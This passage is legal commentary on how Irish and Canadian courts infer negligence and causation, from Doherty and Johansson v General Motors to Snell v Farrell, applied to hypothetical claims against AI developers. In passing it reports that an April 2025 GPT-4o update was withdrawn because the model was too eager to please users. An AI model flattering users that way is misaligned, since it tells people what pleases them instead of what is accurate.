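It is unclear which of the four forms of help *Lindsay* gives a claimant. In *Doherty* the Supreme Court called the hospital's burden evidential. But a defendant who must prove its care on the balance of probabilities loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is how a reversed legal burden works. O'Flaherty's remark that the case goes back to the claimant fits better with a presumption that disappears once the defendant has answered it. A developer would be unwise to rely on the milder reading, because another Irish decision, *Merriman v Greenhills Foods* (1996), required the defendant to prove that it was not negligent.

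### Why the Supreme Court ordered a new trial

The hospital appealed, and in July 2004 Chief Justice Keane, with the agreement of the other two judges, set O'Donovan's decision aside. He mainly objected to the demand for actual recollection. The staff were testifying seven years after a routine operation, and it was "unfair and unreasonable" to hold that they could not prove their care without remembering it. O'Donovan should have weighed their usual practice, what he could properly infer from the records, and their evidence that they had never seen an accident of this kind.

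In support, Keane cited *Delaney v Southmead Health Authority* (1995), an English Court of Appeal case about a patient who had a similar nerve injury after a 45-minute operation. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith observed in that case that a doctor with a regular practice can often say only that he would have followed it.

Keane also thought that O'Donovan had given too much weight to the three missing witnesses. If the people who did testify were credible, and their evidence showed that the hospital had taken care, the judge could not disregard it just because others had not testified.

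The remaining error was that O'Donovan chose between the neurologists' diagnoses before considering the theatre procedures. Keane said the procedures were relevant to the diagnosis too, because a traction injury requires something to have pulled on the nerves. The evidence about the drip, for example, made Harvey's account less likely.

The order matters because, on O'Donovan's reasoning, a hospital with better procedures has a worse defence. If the procedures make an injury impossible and the injury happened, somebody must have departed from them. Keane avoided this problem by using the procedures to test whether the injury had happened at all, but that works only when the injury is in doubt. If a surgeon has left a swab inside a patient, which is one of Keane's examples of a fact nobody can challenge, it hardly helps to prove that the staff always count the swabs.

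Keane said that there was evidence on which a judge might find for Doherty, and he called the hospital's record keeping "singularly inadequate". *Doherty* is therefore authority that evidence of usual practice can discharge the burden, but the Supreme Court left a new trial to decide whether the hospital's evidence did. Keane also doubted whether res ipsa loquitur necessarily applied when experts disagreed about the injury itself, but he did not have to decide, because the hospital had accepted that the doctrine would apply if the judge found a traction injury.

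### Two defendants who lost

In September 1985 a truck driver for Greenhills Foods heard a heavy metallic clunk while leaving Ballybofey in County Donegal. He stopped, checked all four wheels and saw nothing wrong. About five miles later, the truck swerved off the road into a bog and he broke his wrist. One leaf of a front spring had fractured. A metallurgist found no sign of an earlier defect in it. The High Court dismissed the driver's claim, saying that the maintenance had been reasonable and that res ipsa loquitur did not apply.

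The employer argued on appeal that the broken spring explained the accident, so the doctrine did not apply. Mr Justice Blayney, in his judgment on vLex, rejected this because the explanation "did not go far enough". Nobody had explained why the spring broke. The driver could not know why it broke or how the employer had maintained the truck, but the employer knew or ought to have known both.

The employer also complained that it was unfair to make it explain the inexplicable. Blayney replied that the employer did not have to, because it could instead prove that it had taken all reasonable care to make the truck safe. According to the headnote, the driver won his appeal because the employer had not proved that it had maintained the truck properly.

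An AI developer might try the employer's first argument by saying that a chatbot gave dangerous advice because it "hallucinated", the usual term for when a language model confidently makes something up. That is like naming the part that broke without explaining why it broke. A court following *Merriman* would want to know why the model did this, or else what the developer had done to prevent it.

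The other losing defendant was the ESB, the electricity company whose power line touched Thomas Cosgrove's harvester. Its defence in the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Cosgrove -v- Ryan & anor* (2008) relied on theories. Its barrister suggested to Cosgrove that he should have carried an insulated rod to check the height of the wires, used a measuring device designed for architects, or paid somebody to watch. Mr Justice Geoghegan thought these ideas unreal. No contractor worked that way, and the ESB called no witness to say that they should.

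The ESB's barrister did not raise the sloping-ground theory until the 468th question to Cosgrove's engineer. Geoghegan inferred from this that the ESB's own investigation, if it had made one, had not produced the idea. The theory assumed a slope something like the ramp into the courthouse, but the engineer said the field was nothing like that. The ESB's outside expert was not certain how the company measured its 15-foot clearance. Cosgrove's barrister argued that the clearance must allow for ordinary humps in the ground. In the absence of evidence from the ESB, Geoghegan found this argument "wholly persuasive".

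He noted that textbook writers considered the exact limits of res ipsa loquitur unsettled, and said he was happy not to have to settle them because Cosgrove's unanswered case was enough. He accepted that the ESB might have cleared itself if it had called the right witnesses. He was also influenced by the danger of electricity, which he said lowers what a claimant has to prove, and a developer could distinguish the case on that ground. Courts might not consider a chatbot similarly dangerous, though software that controls heavy machinery is a closer match.

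*Cosgrove* and *Doherty* treat missing witnesses differently, but the decisions are compatible. In *Doherty*, the hospital called the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the theatre sister and several nurses, and left out three people. In *Cosgrove*, the ESB called none of its employees. A developer probably does not have to call every engineer who worked on a model, but it should call somebody who knows at first hand how the company tested it.

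### What a developer could prove without a log

Suppose the AI-controlled crane from the earlier example dropped its pallet a year ago, and the developer has since deleted the log in the ordinary course of business. The developer now has the onus of proving that it was not careless, but it cannot explain why the crane let go. Under *Doherty*, it could still try to prove that it took care by giving evidence of its standard process. Its head of testing might testify that the company puts every new version through thousands of simulated lifts and releases no version that drops a load.

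A court should first ask whether the developer followed this process. A written policy would not be enough, just as it was not enough in *Kirby v Hotel Kilkenny*, where the hotel could not show that staff had made their scheduled checks. The developer would need evidence that it tested the version running on the day of the harm, such as the test results and a record of the decision to release it.

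The tests must also be relevant to the failure that occurred. The rails and pillow slips in *Doherty* were there to stop arms from falling, which is what Harvey said had happened. If the pallet was unusually heavy or badly wrapped, the court would want to know whether the simulations included pallets like it.

*Lindsay* requires care from beginning to end, which could demand more of a developer than of a hospital. An operation lasts a few hours, but a developer's duty could extend over several years and cover the choice of training data, the tests, the release and the response to other customers' complaints. A developer that proved excellent testing before release but offered no evidence of how it handled later complaints would leave part of that period unexplained.

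The developer would probably also argue that if something had gone wrong, it would have noticed. This is the argument about the drip, and it depends on a reliable system for recording trouble. Doherty's lawyers pointed out that a hospital that failed to record a patient's agony might also have failed to record a fallen arm. A claimant could attack a developer in the same way by finding a known incident that never reached its incident reports. And a developer that has deleted the log cannot invite the court to infer anything from the absence of an error message in it. (Deletion after the developer learns of a claim raises separate issues, which came up in *Benavides v Tesla*.)

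Courts accept evidence of usual practice from doctors because nobody can remember one routine patient among hundreds. The best attack on such evidence from a developer may be that this reason does not apply, because computers normally record test results as they run. A developer therefore has less excuse for offering a witness's general description of its methods. *Ratcliffe* shows how much a record made at the time can add. The patient had lasting nerve damage after an injection into his spine, and the anaesthetist described his usual technique. But the trial judge found the hospital's note conclusive. It recorded that clear spinal fluid had come back through the needle, which meant that the needle was not in the spinal cord. The judge found that the anaesthetist had taken care, although the cause of the damage remained unknown.

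A claimant could also question whether courts should be as forgiving about software as about bodies. In *Delaney*, Stuart-Smith said the patient's argument might have been unanswerable if the human body were a machine whose internal workings people could see. An AI model is man-made, but its developer would reply that it is more like a body for this purpose, because nobody can yet read its workings reliably. I find this only partly convincing as a matter of principle, because the developer chose to sell a product it could not fully explain.

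Unlike a surgeon, the developer can also run the same version of the system again under similar conditions. If it has kept that version but has not tried this, the claimant can ask why.

Testing gives the developer one advantage over the hospital. O'Donovan reasoned that Doherty's injury proved a departure from the procedures, because the procedures would have prevented it. No honest developer would say its tests rule out every failure, so a pallet could be dropped despite careful testing. But to use this defence, the developer must admit it expected some failures. The claimant would then ask how many it expected, whether it warned the warehouse, and why it did not fit a mechanical catch.

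## Johansson v General Motors: inferring a manufacturer's negligence in Canada

Canada's Supreme Court abandoned res ipsa loquitur in *Fontaine v British Columbia (Official Administrator)* (1998). In *Johansson v. General Motors of Canada Ltd* (2012), the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal held that a jury could still infer a carmaker's negligence from a faulty part, even though the injured driver had no direct evidence of how the company had inspected or tested it.

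### Two hunters in a river bed

*Fontaine* concerned two hunters who died when their truck left a road in British Columbia and ended up in a river bed. Nobody saw the accident. A later judgment, quoted by the legal software company Alexi, describes heavy rain, strong winds and washouts that weekend. It also describes police evidence that water had probably collected in a dip where the truck left the road. The passenger's widow, Beth Fontaine, claimed the driver had been negligent. She lost in two lower courts. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case information* page shows that the judges dismissed her final appeal on 14 November 1997, the day they heard it, and gave written reasons the following March.

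The Court of Appeal for British Columbia explained those reasons in *Nason v. Nunes* (2008), a case about a pickup truck that rolled over in winter. Justice Major thought that vehicles leave the road in severe weather even when their drivers are careful, so the accident did not by itself suggest negligence. He added that the law would be better served if courts treated res ipsa loquitur as "expired", because it had only been a way of handling circumstantial evidence.

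Under *Fontaine*, the judge or jury weighs the circumstantial evidence together with any direct evidence and decides whether the claimant has established a prima facie case of negligence on the balance of probabilities. If so, the defendant loses unless it produces evidence that negates that case. The stronger the inference of negligence, the stronger the explanation the defendant needs. The claim fails if the defendant's explanation is as consistent with reasonable care as the accident is with negligence.

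*Fontaine* can be read as giving claimants a permitted inference, the weakest of the four forms of help, although Major's word "must" sounds like a rebuttable presumption. Major adopted a textbook passage saying that the jury "may, but need not, find negligence", and that the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Justice Newbury suggested in *Nason* that "must" describes the end of the trial, when the court has weighed all the evidence. A claimant whose evidence has persuaded the court will then win unless something outweighs that evidence, as in most civil cases.

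Trial judges have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to the defendant. One held that once a passenger proves an injury on a public bus, the operator has to prove that it was not negligent. Alexander Holburn's *The Burden Of Proving Negligence* (2017), a law firm's note, reports that British Columbia's Court of Appeal rejected this. The legal burden stays with the passenger, though "in practical terms" the operator has to answer a prima facie case. The passenger kept his award because the trial judge had also found that the driver braked abruptly.

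A claim can also fail before the defendant has to answer it. In *Michel v Doe*, a rock fell from a loaded logging truck and seriously injured a man, and nobody identified the driver. *BC Personal Injury Claims and Circumstantial Evidence* quotes the appeal judgment. The trial judge had found that a careful haulier would inspect the load for loose debris, but he could not tell where in the load the rock had been, and it might have been in the middle, where a careful inspection would have missed it. The claim failed because the evidence was equally consistent with care and carelessness.

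### The Johanssons' car

On 25 October 1998, a sunny day, Maria Johansson was driving to a flea market in Saint John, New Brunswick, on a road she knew well. On a left bend, her 1997 Chevrolet Lumina went to the right, hit a culvert and ended up in a ditch. She suffered a permanent brain injury and remembered nothing of the accident. Her son and his girlfriend, in the back, had noticed nothing unusual on the road. A salvage company bought the wreck, and Johansson did not sue.

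In February 2004, General Motors of Canada (GM Canada) warned the family in a recall notice that a bearing in the power steering could separate, and that a few drivers who tried to turn left might feel the steering "assist towards the right". Johansson's husband thought this described her accident "to a 'T'". She sued GM Canada for negligence.

Johansson's lawyers presented evidence to a jury for eight days in 2011. GM Canada then asked the judge for a non-suit, which is the dismissal of a claim after the claimant has presented her evidence because no reasonable jury could find for her. The judge must assume that the claimant's evidence is true and read it in the way most favourable to her. Justice Murphy accepted that a jury could find that the bearing was defective and had caused the accident. But he thought there was no evidence of what care a carmaker should take over parts from a supplier,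 or of how GM Canada had fallen short. He dismissed the claim and ordered Johansson to pay $65,502.58 in costs.

Murphy had considered reversing the onus. He cited *Snell v Farrell*, a Supreme Court case about inferring causation, for the principle that a party with particular knowledge of a matter may have to prove it. He wrote that he "would not hesitate to consider a reverse onus approach" if he were convinced that manufacturers were escaping liability because claimants could not prove breach. He kept the traditional rule, even though he believed that *Fontaine* had made breach "substantially more difficult" to prove. In *Quinn*, Kearns had similarly left open the possibility of reversing the onus on causation, but had not done so.

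### Why the case should have gone to the jury

Justice Fichaud, writing for a unanimous Court of Appeal, restored the claim without reversing the burden of proof. He thought Murphy had misread *Fontaine* by assuming that res ipsa loquitur used to put a burden on defendants and that the Supreme Court had returned it to claimants. Fichaud answered that the Latin phrase had only been a name for the way juries assess circumstantial evidence, so dropping it did not make any inference less reasonable.

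He relied on an example Justice Rowe gave in a 2005 case about a fatal house fire in Newfoundland. Someone drives a new car out of the dealership and crashes at the first intersection because the brakes fail. Rowe thought it would be wrong to make the driver also prove that the manufacturer had failed to take reasonable measures against brake failure. New brakes are not supposed to fail, so the failure is a prima facie case, and the manufacturer can answer by showing what measures it took.

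Two older decisions supported the same conclusion. In *Smith v Inglis* (1978), which concerned a refrigerator, Nova Scotia's appeal court held that a claimant need not show "exactly where and how the negligent deed was done". The claimant only had to show that the defect was probably there when the refrigerator left the factory, and could do so by showing that nobody else was likely to have created it afterwards. In *Farro v Nutone* (1990), an exhaust fan started a fire that destroyed the defective part, which came from an outside supplier. The trial judge dismissed the claim because there was no evidence of how manufacturers ought to make such parts. Ontario's Court of Appeal reversed that decision and found the fan's manufacturer liable.

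*Farro* also confirms that a manufacturer must take reasonable care over components it buys from others. This mattered to Johansson because GM Canada had only assembled the car, while Delphi, a subsidiary of its American parent, had made the steering mechanism. An AI company that builds a product on another developer's model could be in GM Canada's position. It would have to take reasonable care to check that the model was safe for that use, and could not simply blame the supplier.

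GM Canada objected that letting the case continue would impose strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Fichaud thought this confused strict liability with a jury inferring negligence. GM Canada would lose only if the jury, after hearing all the evidence, concluded that it had been negligent.

The distinction is sound in law, but it may make little difference to a manufacturer in practice. Fichaud quoted a textbook's view that when a manufacturing defect has caused an injury, "the inference of negligence is practically irresistible". He also relied on *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), in which a man developed dermatitis from excess sulphites in his new garments. The manufacturer's process was meant to be foolproof, so the Privy Council reasoned that if sulphites had got through, somebody must have been at fault.

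So in *Grant* the manufacturer's good process counted against it, as the hospital's did in *Doherty* until the appeal. But the injury in *Doherty* was in dispute, whereas in *Grant* the sulphites were definitely in the garments. A developer whose model has undoubtedly done something its tests were supposed to rule out would be closer to *Grant*.

### Whether the claimant needed an expert on carmaking

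Murphy had required Johansson to produce either a regulatory standard that GM Canada had failed to meet or expert evidence about the industry. He based the expert requirement on cases about doctors and other professionals. Fichaud disagreed, reasoning that the law measures professionals against the practices of their profession, and outsiders usually need an expert to tell them what those practices are. He gave the example of an obstetrician whose patient contracted HIV through artificial insemination in the early 1980s, a case that depended on what gynaecologists knew about the risk at the time.

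GM Canada, by contrast, had to take reasonable care in the circumstances. The Supreme Court had said in an earlier case that these include how likely and how serious the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent it. Courts may also consider industry practice and regulations, but a claimant can prove breach without them. Fichaud pointed out that a defendant can follow industry practice and still be negligent, so claimants do not always have to produce evidence of that practice. He said defendants more commonly introduce it.

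Fichaud accepted that some subjects are too specialized for a jury to judge without an expert. But Johansson had called an engineer, who took the jury through the steering components and video of the bearings failing in tests. GM Canada's lawyer had also told the appeal judges, "We know exactly how this defect arose." The remaining question was whether a reasonable company would have taken precautions, such as inspection or testing, to find the fault before selling the car. Fichaud said that "when the driver steers left, the car shouldn't turn right", and he thought a jury could decide the question.

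This helps AI claimants less than it first appears. A jury can tell without an expert that a warehouse crane should not drop its load. But it is much further from everyday experience to judge whether a reasonable developer would have filtered certain documents out of its training data, or run another month of tests. A claimant would be unwise to go to trial without an expert on that question, and the expert would want to see the developer's records.

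### Evidence from the manufacturer

Johansson's strongest evidence on breach came from General Motors. In an internal memo to dealers, the company admitted that some bearings "were not manufactured properly". A GM Canada manager, questioned before the trial, agreed that the parts were defective. The American parent had filmed the tests. Its documents also suggested that the fault was avoidable, because other General Motors cars from the same years did not have it and dealers could fix it with a standard repair. In its sales brochure, General Motors called the car "tried, tested and true", and Fichaud thought a jury might wonder how such a car had left the plant with faulty steering.

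Much of this evidence existed only because the American road safety regulator had asked General Motors to investigate. The company recalled about 1.5 million cars in 2002 and another 824,186, including Luminas, in late 2003. If the regulator had not acted, Johansson would probably never have learned of the fault. A rule that lets juries infer negligence helped her only because she already had facts to support the inference.

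She also nearly lost because her lawyers had not yet introduced some of their evidence. They had 121 pages of complaints to General Motors, which recorded about a thousand steering failures and went back to 1996, two years before her accident. These could have shown that the company knew about the problem. Murphy had ruled them admissible to show that GM Canada had received complaints, but not to show that the complaints were true. Her lawyers were saving them for the cross-examination of GM Canada's witnesses, but the company asked for the non-suit before calling any. The complaints were never in evidence, so Fichaud could not consider them. A claimant who has an AI developer's incident reports should introduce them as part of her own case.

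The Court of Appeal cancelled the costs order and ordered a new trial with a new jury. It did not find that GM Canada had been negligent. The company could still have disputed the cause, since its manager had testified that the steering pulled the wrong way only in very rare cases, after the bearing had failed completely.

### What could serve as a recall notice for an AI model

Johansson learned from the recall documents what the fault was, how it could cause an accident like hers, and that it began in the factory. Someone suing an AI developer is unlikely to find all of this in one place, but several kinds of document could contain part of it.

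Like the complaints to General Motors, an incident report from before the claimant's injury may prove only that the developer received it. It also usually won't show why the model failed.

A rollback, in which a developer withdraws a new version and restores the previous one, suggests that the new version was worse and that a safer alternative already existed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days because the updated model was too eager to please users. OpenAI then published an explanation, admitting that its checks before release had not specifically measured this tendency and that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. For somebody harmed by that version, these admissions would be better evidence of breach than Johansson's recall notice, which did not show what GM Canada had checked before it sold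 the car.

A published evaluation can show how often a model fails at a particular task. An evaluation published after the injury can also help, as tests from 2002 helped explain the 1998 accident in Johansson, but only if it covers the version that injured the claimant. A developer can change a model without changing its name, whereas Johansson's bearing had been in her car since it left the factory.

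Developers can also correct a model on their own servers without contacting anybody. General Motors had to tell owners about the fault because the owners had to bring their cars in for repair. Unless a law requires the developer to announce the correction, the injured person may never hear of it.

Hosting does make one part of the claim easier to prove. Under *Smith v Inglis*, the claimant has to show that the defect was present when the product left the manufacturer. A hosted model stays under the developer's control, so nobody can have altered its weights without the developer's involvement. The developer could still blame the deployer's instructions or software. If the developer published the weights and the deployer trained the model further, the claimant would have to show that the defect existed before that training.

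### Faulty parts, faulty designs and error rates

A badly made bearing is a manufacturing defect, meaning the product differs from what its maker intended. The inference of negligence is strongest for this kind of defect, because the manufacturer's own design shows how the part should have been made. Some AI failures are similar. For example, a developer might load the wrong version of a model or switch off a safety filter by mistake.

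Most harmful outputs probably do not come from mistakes like these. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, and the copy that gave dangerous advice may be what the developer meant to release. If so, the claimant has to criticise the design. In design cases, such as *Rentway v Laidlaw* (1989) in Ontario, Canadian courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether a safer design was feasible. The harm alone is weak evidence on those points, since a useful and carefully designed product can still injure people. To propose a safer design, the claimant may need to know which alternatives the developer tried and rejected.

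Whether a court can infer negligence from an accident also depends on how common carelessness is, as well as how much it raises the risk. Suppose that crane software from careful developers drops one load in 100,000, and software from careless developers drops five. If each group performs half of all lifts, five of every six dropped loads come from careless developers, and a court could reasonably infer negligence from a drop. But if careless developers perform only a tenth of the lifts, a million lifts will produce five drops from careless developers and nine from careful ones. Most drops would then happen despite proper care, even though carelessness makes a drop five times as likely.

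Courts make the same judgment, though not by calculation, when they ask whether an accident would ordinarily happen without negligence. In *Fontaine* the answer was yes because of the storm. An AI developer would similarly argue that every model makes some mistakes.

The claimant's best reply is probably to show that the mistake belonged to a narrower group of errors. If the developer's tests showed that its software dropped one in 200 pallets wrapped in black film and almost no others, a worker hit by such a pallet could point to a specific fault that the developer could have found or fixed. That fault would be much more like the recalled bearing than an overall error rate, but the figures for each type of pallet may exist only in the developer's records.

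### Quebec's rule on safety defects

Much of the dispute in *Johansson* would not arise under Quebec's civil-law system. Article 1468 of the Civil Code of Québec makes a manufacturer liable to third parties for injuries caused by a safety defect in a movable thing. Article 1469 defines such a defect as a lack of the safety that people are normally entitled to expect. The cause may be poor design, poor manufacture or inadequate warnings. The injured person must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

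Article 1473 then gives the manufacturer two defences, each of which it must prove. The first is that the victim knew or could have known of the defect, or could have foreseen the injury. The second is that nobody could have known of the defect given the state of knowledge when the manufacturer supplied the product, and that the manufacturer properly informed people once it found out. The manufacturer usually has the best evidence on the second defence.

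Under these rules, Johansson would not have needed evidence of how carmakers inspect parts from suppliers. The recall notice would have been strong evidence of a safety defect, and GM Canada would have had to prove a defence under Article 1473. Showing that its own inspections were reasonable would not have been enough if anyone could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available at the time.

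A claimant suing an AI developer in Quebec would still face the problem of error rates, because people may not be entitled to expect a model that never makes mistakes. She would also have to persuade the court that the Code's term "movable thing" includes an AI system used over the internet, which the developer might call a service. But the developer would bear the legal burden of proving any defence based on the limits of scientific knowledge. If it knew before release that its models sometimes invent facts, it could hardly argue that this weakness was undiscoverable, though it might still argue that a more specific fault was.

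### Canadian claims about AI so far

Canada has little case law on injuries caused by AI products. The best-known chatbot decision, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), concerned a financial loss. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded him about $800 in total. He did not need to prove how the chatbot worked or why it made the mistake. Courts do not have to follow the tribunal's decisions, and the defendant was the chatbot's deployer, whose website also stated the correct rule.

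Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in Parliament in January 2025. It relied on regulatory duties and penalties and would not have reversed the burden of proof in negligence claims.

A much more serious case began in British Columbia but moved to the United States. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier closed her ChatGPT account and considered telling the police but did not, and that she got around the ban with a second account. In March the family of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that it had specific knowledge of the shooter's plans. According to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, the family also alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT in a way that risked making users psychologically dependent.

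Knight reported in April that seven families had sued OpenAI in California and that the lawyers were withdrawing the Canadian claim (*Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI replied that any litigation belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). But when Canadian news publishers sued it over copyright in Ontario, OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November (The Canadian Press, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026).

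British Columbia's government also sued OpenAI in California. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports the attorney general's complaint that the company would not give the province the shooter's conversations. In December a California judge ordered their public release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

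If a Canadian court did hear these claims, the two allegations would need different kinds of proof. The conversations, together with OpenAI's internal discussion of whether to call the police, would be direct evidence of what the company knew, so the families could rely less on inference. The allegation about ChatGPT's design would be harder to prove from the shooting alone. It would probably require evidence about what OpenAI knew of users' dependence on ChatGPT and whether it could have made the product safer.

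## Snell v Farrell: inferring causation when the defendant knows the facts

In *Snell v Farrell* (1990), Canada's Supreme Court considered how a patient could prove causation when the experts could not say what had blinded her. The court left the legal burden on the patient, but allowed judges to infer causation from very little evidence when the defendant knows more about the facts than the plaintiff.

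### An operation that should have stopped

Margaret Snell, aged 70, lost the sight in her right eye after Dr Farrell removed a cataract and implanted a lens. According to the headnote of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Snell v. Farrell* (1990), she bled behind the eye during the operation. The trial judge found Farrell negligent for continuing after the bleeding started, but did not blame him for the bleeding itself.

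The inside of the eye took nine months to clear of blood. By then the optic nerve had lost its blood supply and wasted away. The bleeding could have caused this, but so could high blood pressure, diabetes or severe glaucoma, and Farrell had all three. The experts accepted that the bleeding was a reasonable explanation, but none on either side would say it was the cause.

The trial judge reversed the burden of proof and awarded her $25,000. He relied on *McGhee v National Coal Board*, a British case about a workman who developed dermatitis after his employer failed to provide washing facilities. Lord Wilberforce, one of the judges in *McGhee*, had reasoned that a defendant who negligently creates a risk of a certain kind of harm should have to disprove causation if the claimant then suffers it. New Brunswick's Court of Appeal upheld the award on the same basis.

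### Why the patient kept her award

Justice Sopinka, writing for all seven Supreme Court judges, rejected the reversed burden. He agreed with the House of Lords, which had by then reinterpreted *McGhee* as a case in which the judges simply inferred causation from the facts. He also worried about making defendants pay for injuries that might be nobody's fault. He contrasted Snell's claim with one in which two hunters carelessly fire towards the same person and only one hits him. Negligence certainly caused the hunting injury, whereas Snell might have gone blind because of her other illnesses.

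In *Snell v Farrell*, Sopinka traced much of the criticism of the ordinary rules for proving causation to cases about man-made diseases, in which the claimant has probably suffered from the combined wrongdoing of several companies but cannot prove a case against any one of them. But he thought much of the dissatisfaction arose because courts applied the rules too rigidly. In his view, judges did not need scientific precision to find causation and could use ordinary common sense.

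Sopinka then wrote, in a passage that Alexi quotes, that if the facts lie "particularly within the knowledge of the defendant", "very little affirmative evidence" will justify an inference of causation, provided there is no evidence to the contrary. Some people called this shifting the burden, or imposing a "provisional or tactical burden" on the defendant. He disliked both descriptions because the judge is only weighing evidence, and a defendant who offers none risks losing.

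Once the defendant offers contrary evidence, the judge has to weigh both sides' evidence and decide whether the claimant's case is more likely than not. According to another passage on Alexi, the judge can apply Lord Mansfield's 1774 maxim that courts should weigh evidence according to each side's power to produce or contradict it. Weak evidence from a claimant who could get nothing better may therefore count for more than similar evidence from a defendant with full records.

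Snell's case met this standard. Farrell was present and could interpret what he saw. He also made the bleeding impossible to detect by continuing to operate, a point that Alexi's *Can a surgeon be negligent in continuing with an operation* quotes from a later judgment. No evidence rebutted the inference that the bleeding had blinded Snell. Sopinka was confident that the trial judge would have drawn that inference if he had not thought the experts' uncertainty prevented it.

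Farrell knew more than Snell about the operation, but there is no sign that he knew why the nerve had died. In *Hanrahan*, Henchy would have shifted the burden of proof only to a defendant with a special capacity to prove the disputed matter. *Snell* gives claimants less help, because it allows an inference of causation but leaves the burden with them. However, it doesn't require the defendant to have that special capacity. This could suit claims about AI, since a developer may know a great deal about how it built and tested a model without being able to explain a particular answer.

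### A cancer diagnosed too late

*When the Defendant's Fault Deprives the Plaintiff of Evidence of Causation* (Boctor, 2015) describes the case of Marc Émond, a non-smoker who exercised regularly. In November 2005 he had a chest X-ray as part of his annual check-up, and the radiologist noticed a lesion and recommended another scan. Émond had a second X-ray in January 2006, but his doctors did not diagnose lung cancer until after another check-up and X-ray that December, and he died at 47.

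His partner sued two doctors in Quebec, and the trial judge found both negligent. The remaining question was whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved him. That depended largely on how far the cancer had spread by November 2005. Because the doctors had not investigated it properly, all three expert witnesses had to speculate about its stage.

The trial judge recognised that she could infer causation against the doctors because their negligence had made it impossible to prove. She chose not to, and preferred the evidence of their expert, who admitted he was uncertain. She awarded damages for the anguish caused by the doctors' handling of the case, but not for the death. Quebec's Court of Appeal reversed her on causation. According to Mondaq, the majority read *Snell* as requiring the inference whenever a defendant's negligence has undermined the claimant's ability to prove causation.

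In *Benhaim v St-Germain* (2016), the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by four votes to three. The headnote in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2016) states that a judge may draw the inference in such a case but does not have to. It is part of ordinary fact-finding, so an appeal court can interfere only if the judge made an obvious mistake that affected the result. (Quebec's Civil Code calls this kind of inference a "presumption of fact", but it is only a permitted inference and not a rebuttable presumption.)

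The three dissenting judges agreed that the inference was discretionary, but thought that the trial judge had made obvious mistakes about the evidence, including overlooking how long Émond survived. The doctors argued that he would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis. But patients diagnosed with stage III or IV lung cancer typically live for 8 to 12 months, and Émond lived for more than 31 months after the first X-ray. The dissenters took this to suggest that the cancer had still been at an earlier stage when the doctors should have found it. They thought that these figures supported the inference, though they would not have based it on statistics alone.

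The majority did not treat the statistics as decisive and said courts should approach such evidence with caution. Caution is reasonable here because Émond's first X-ray was part of a routine check-up, whereas many patients probably learn that they have advanced lung cancer only after they fall ill. Measuring survival from a chance finding starts the count earlier, so he would have seemed to live longer than they did even if his cancer had been equally advanced. That might not explain the whole gap between 12 months and 31, and I think the dissenters were right that the trial judge needed to address it.

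*Benhaim* makes the outcome of such claims hard to predict, because two judges could reach opposite conclusions on the same evidence and an appeal court might have to uphold both. York University's *Benhaim v. St-Germain* (2016), a blog post on the decision, criticizes it for giving little guidance on complicated causation cases beyond confirming that judges have this discretion. *Ediger v Johnston* (2013), an earlier Supreme Court decision that Alexi cites, gives some guidance. The evidence must reasonably support the inference, and the judge should consider which side was better able to produce evidence.

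The decision also leaves a careless defendant with an advantage. If the doctors had ordered proper scans and then ignored the results, Émond's partner would have had evidence of the cancer's stage. Because they never investigated, she had to rely on a judge's willingness to infer it. The missing ultrasound scans in *Quinn* may have helped the defendants in the same way. A Canadian claimant who alleges that an AI developer skipped an obvious safety test should therefore not rely on the missing test alone. Expert evidence of what the test would probably have shown would give the judge a reason to draw the inference.

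### Can a court find a cause that experts cannot?

Many legal scholars disliked *Snell*. The most prominent critic, Lewis Klar, argued that judges who infer causation without scientific evidence of a probable link are in effect accepting the principle of *McGhee*. In his view, they claim to keep the burden of proof on the claimant while lowering the proof required. Other critics thought phrases such as "common sense" and "robust and pragmatic" let judges compensate people they felt sorry for without explaining why.

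Russell Brown gave the fullest defence in *The Possibility of "Inference Causation"* (2010), published in the McGill Law Journal. He agreed that the phrases were empty and did not rely on them. He argued that the critics had misunderstood the difference between scientific and legal proof.

A court needs to be only just over 50 per cent sure that the defendant caused the injury, whereas scientists conventionally report a link only when their results reach 95 per cent confidence. Brown concluded that a court is biased if it sides with the defendant whenever scientists will not commit themselves, because it rejects every claim that falls between the two standards. His arithmetic is too simple, because the 95 per cent figure describes how often a statistical method avoids a certain kind of error, not the probability that this defendant caused this injury. But a cautious scientist may well decline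 to endorse an explanation that is more likely than not, so an expert's silence should not automatically defeat a claim.

Brown also argued that statistics about groups cannot settle what happened to one person. In an example he took from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, 501 of them without having paid. If the organiser sued a spectator at random, there would be a 50.1 per cent chance that this person had not paid. It would be absurd to hold the spectator liable on that basis, since the organiser could then win against all 1,000. The result also depends on which group one chooses. Snell's chance of going blind would look different if one compared her with all cataract patients, with women of her age, or with people with her other illnesses.

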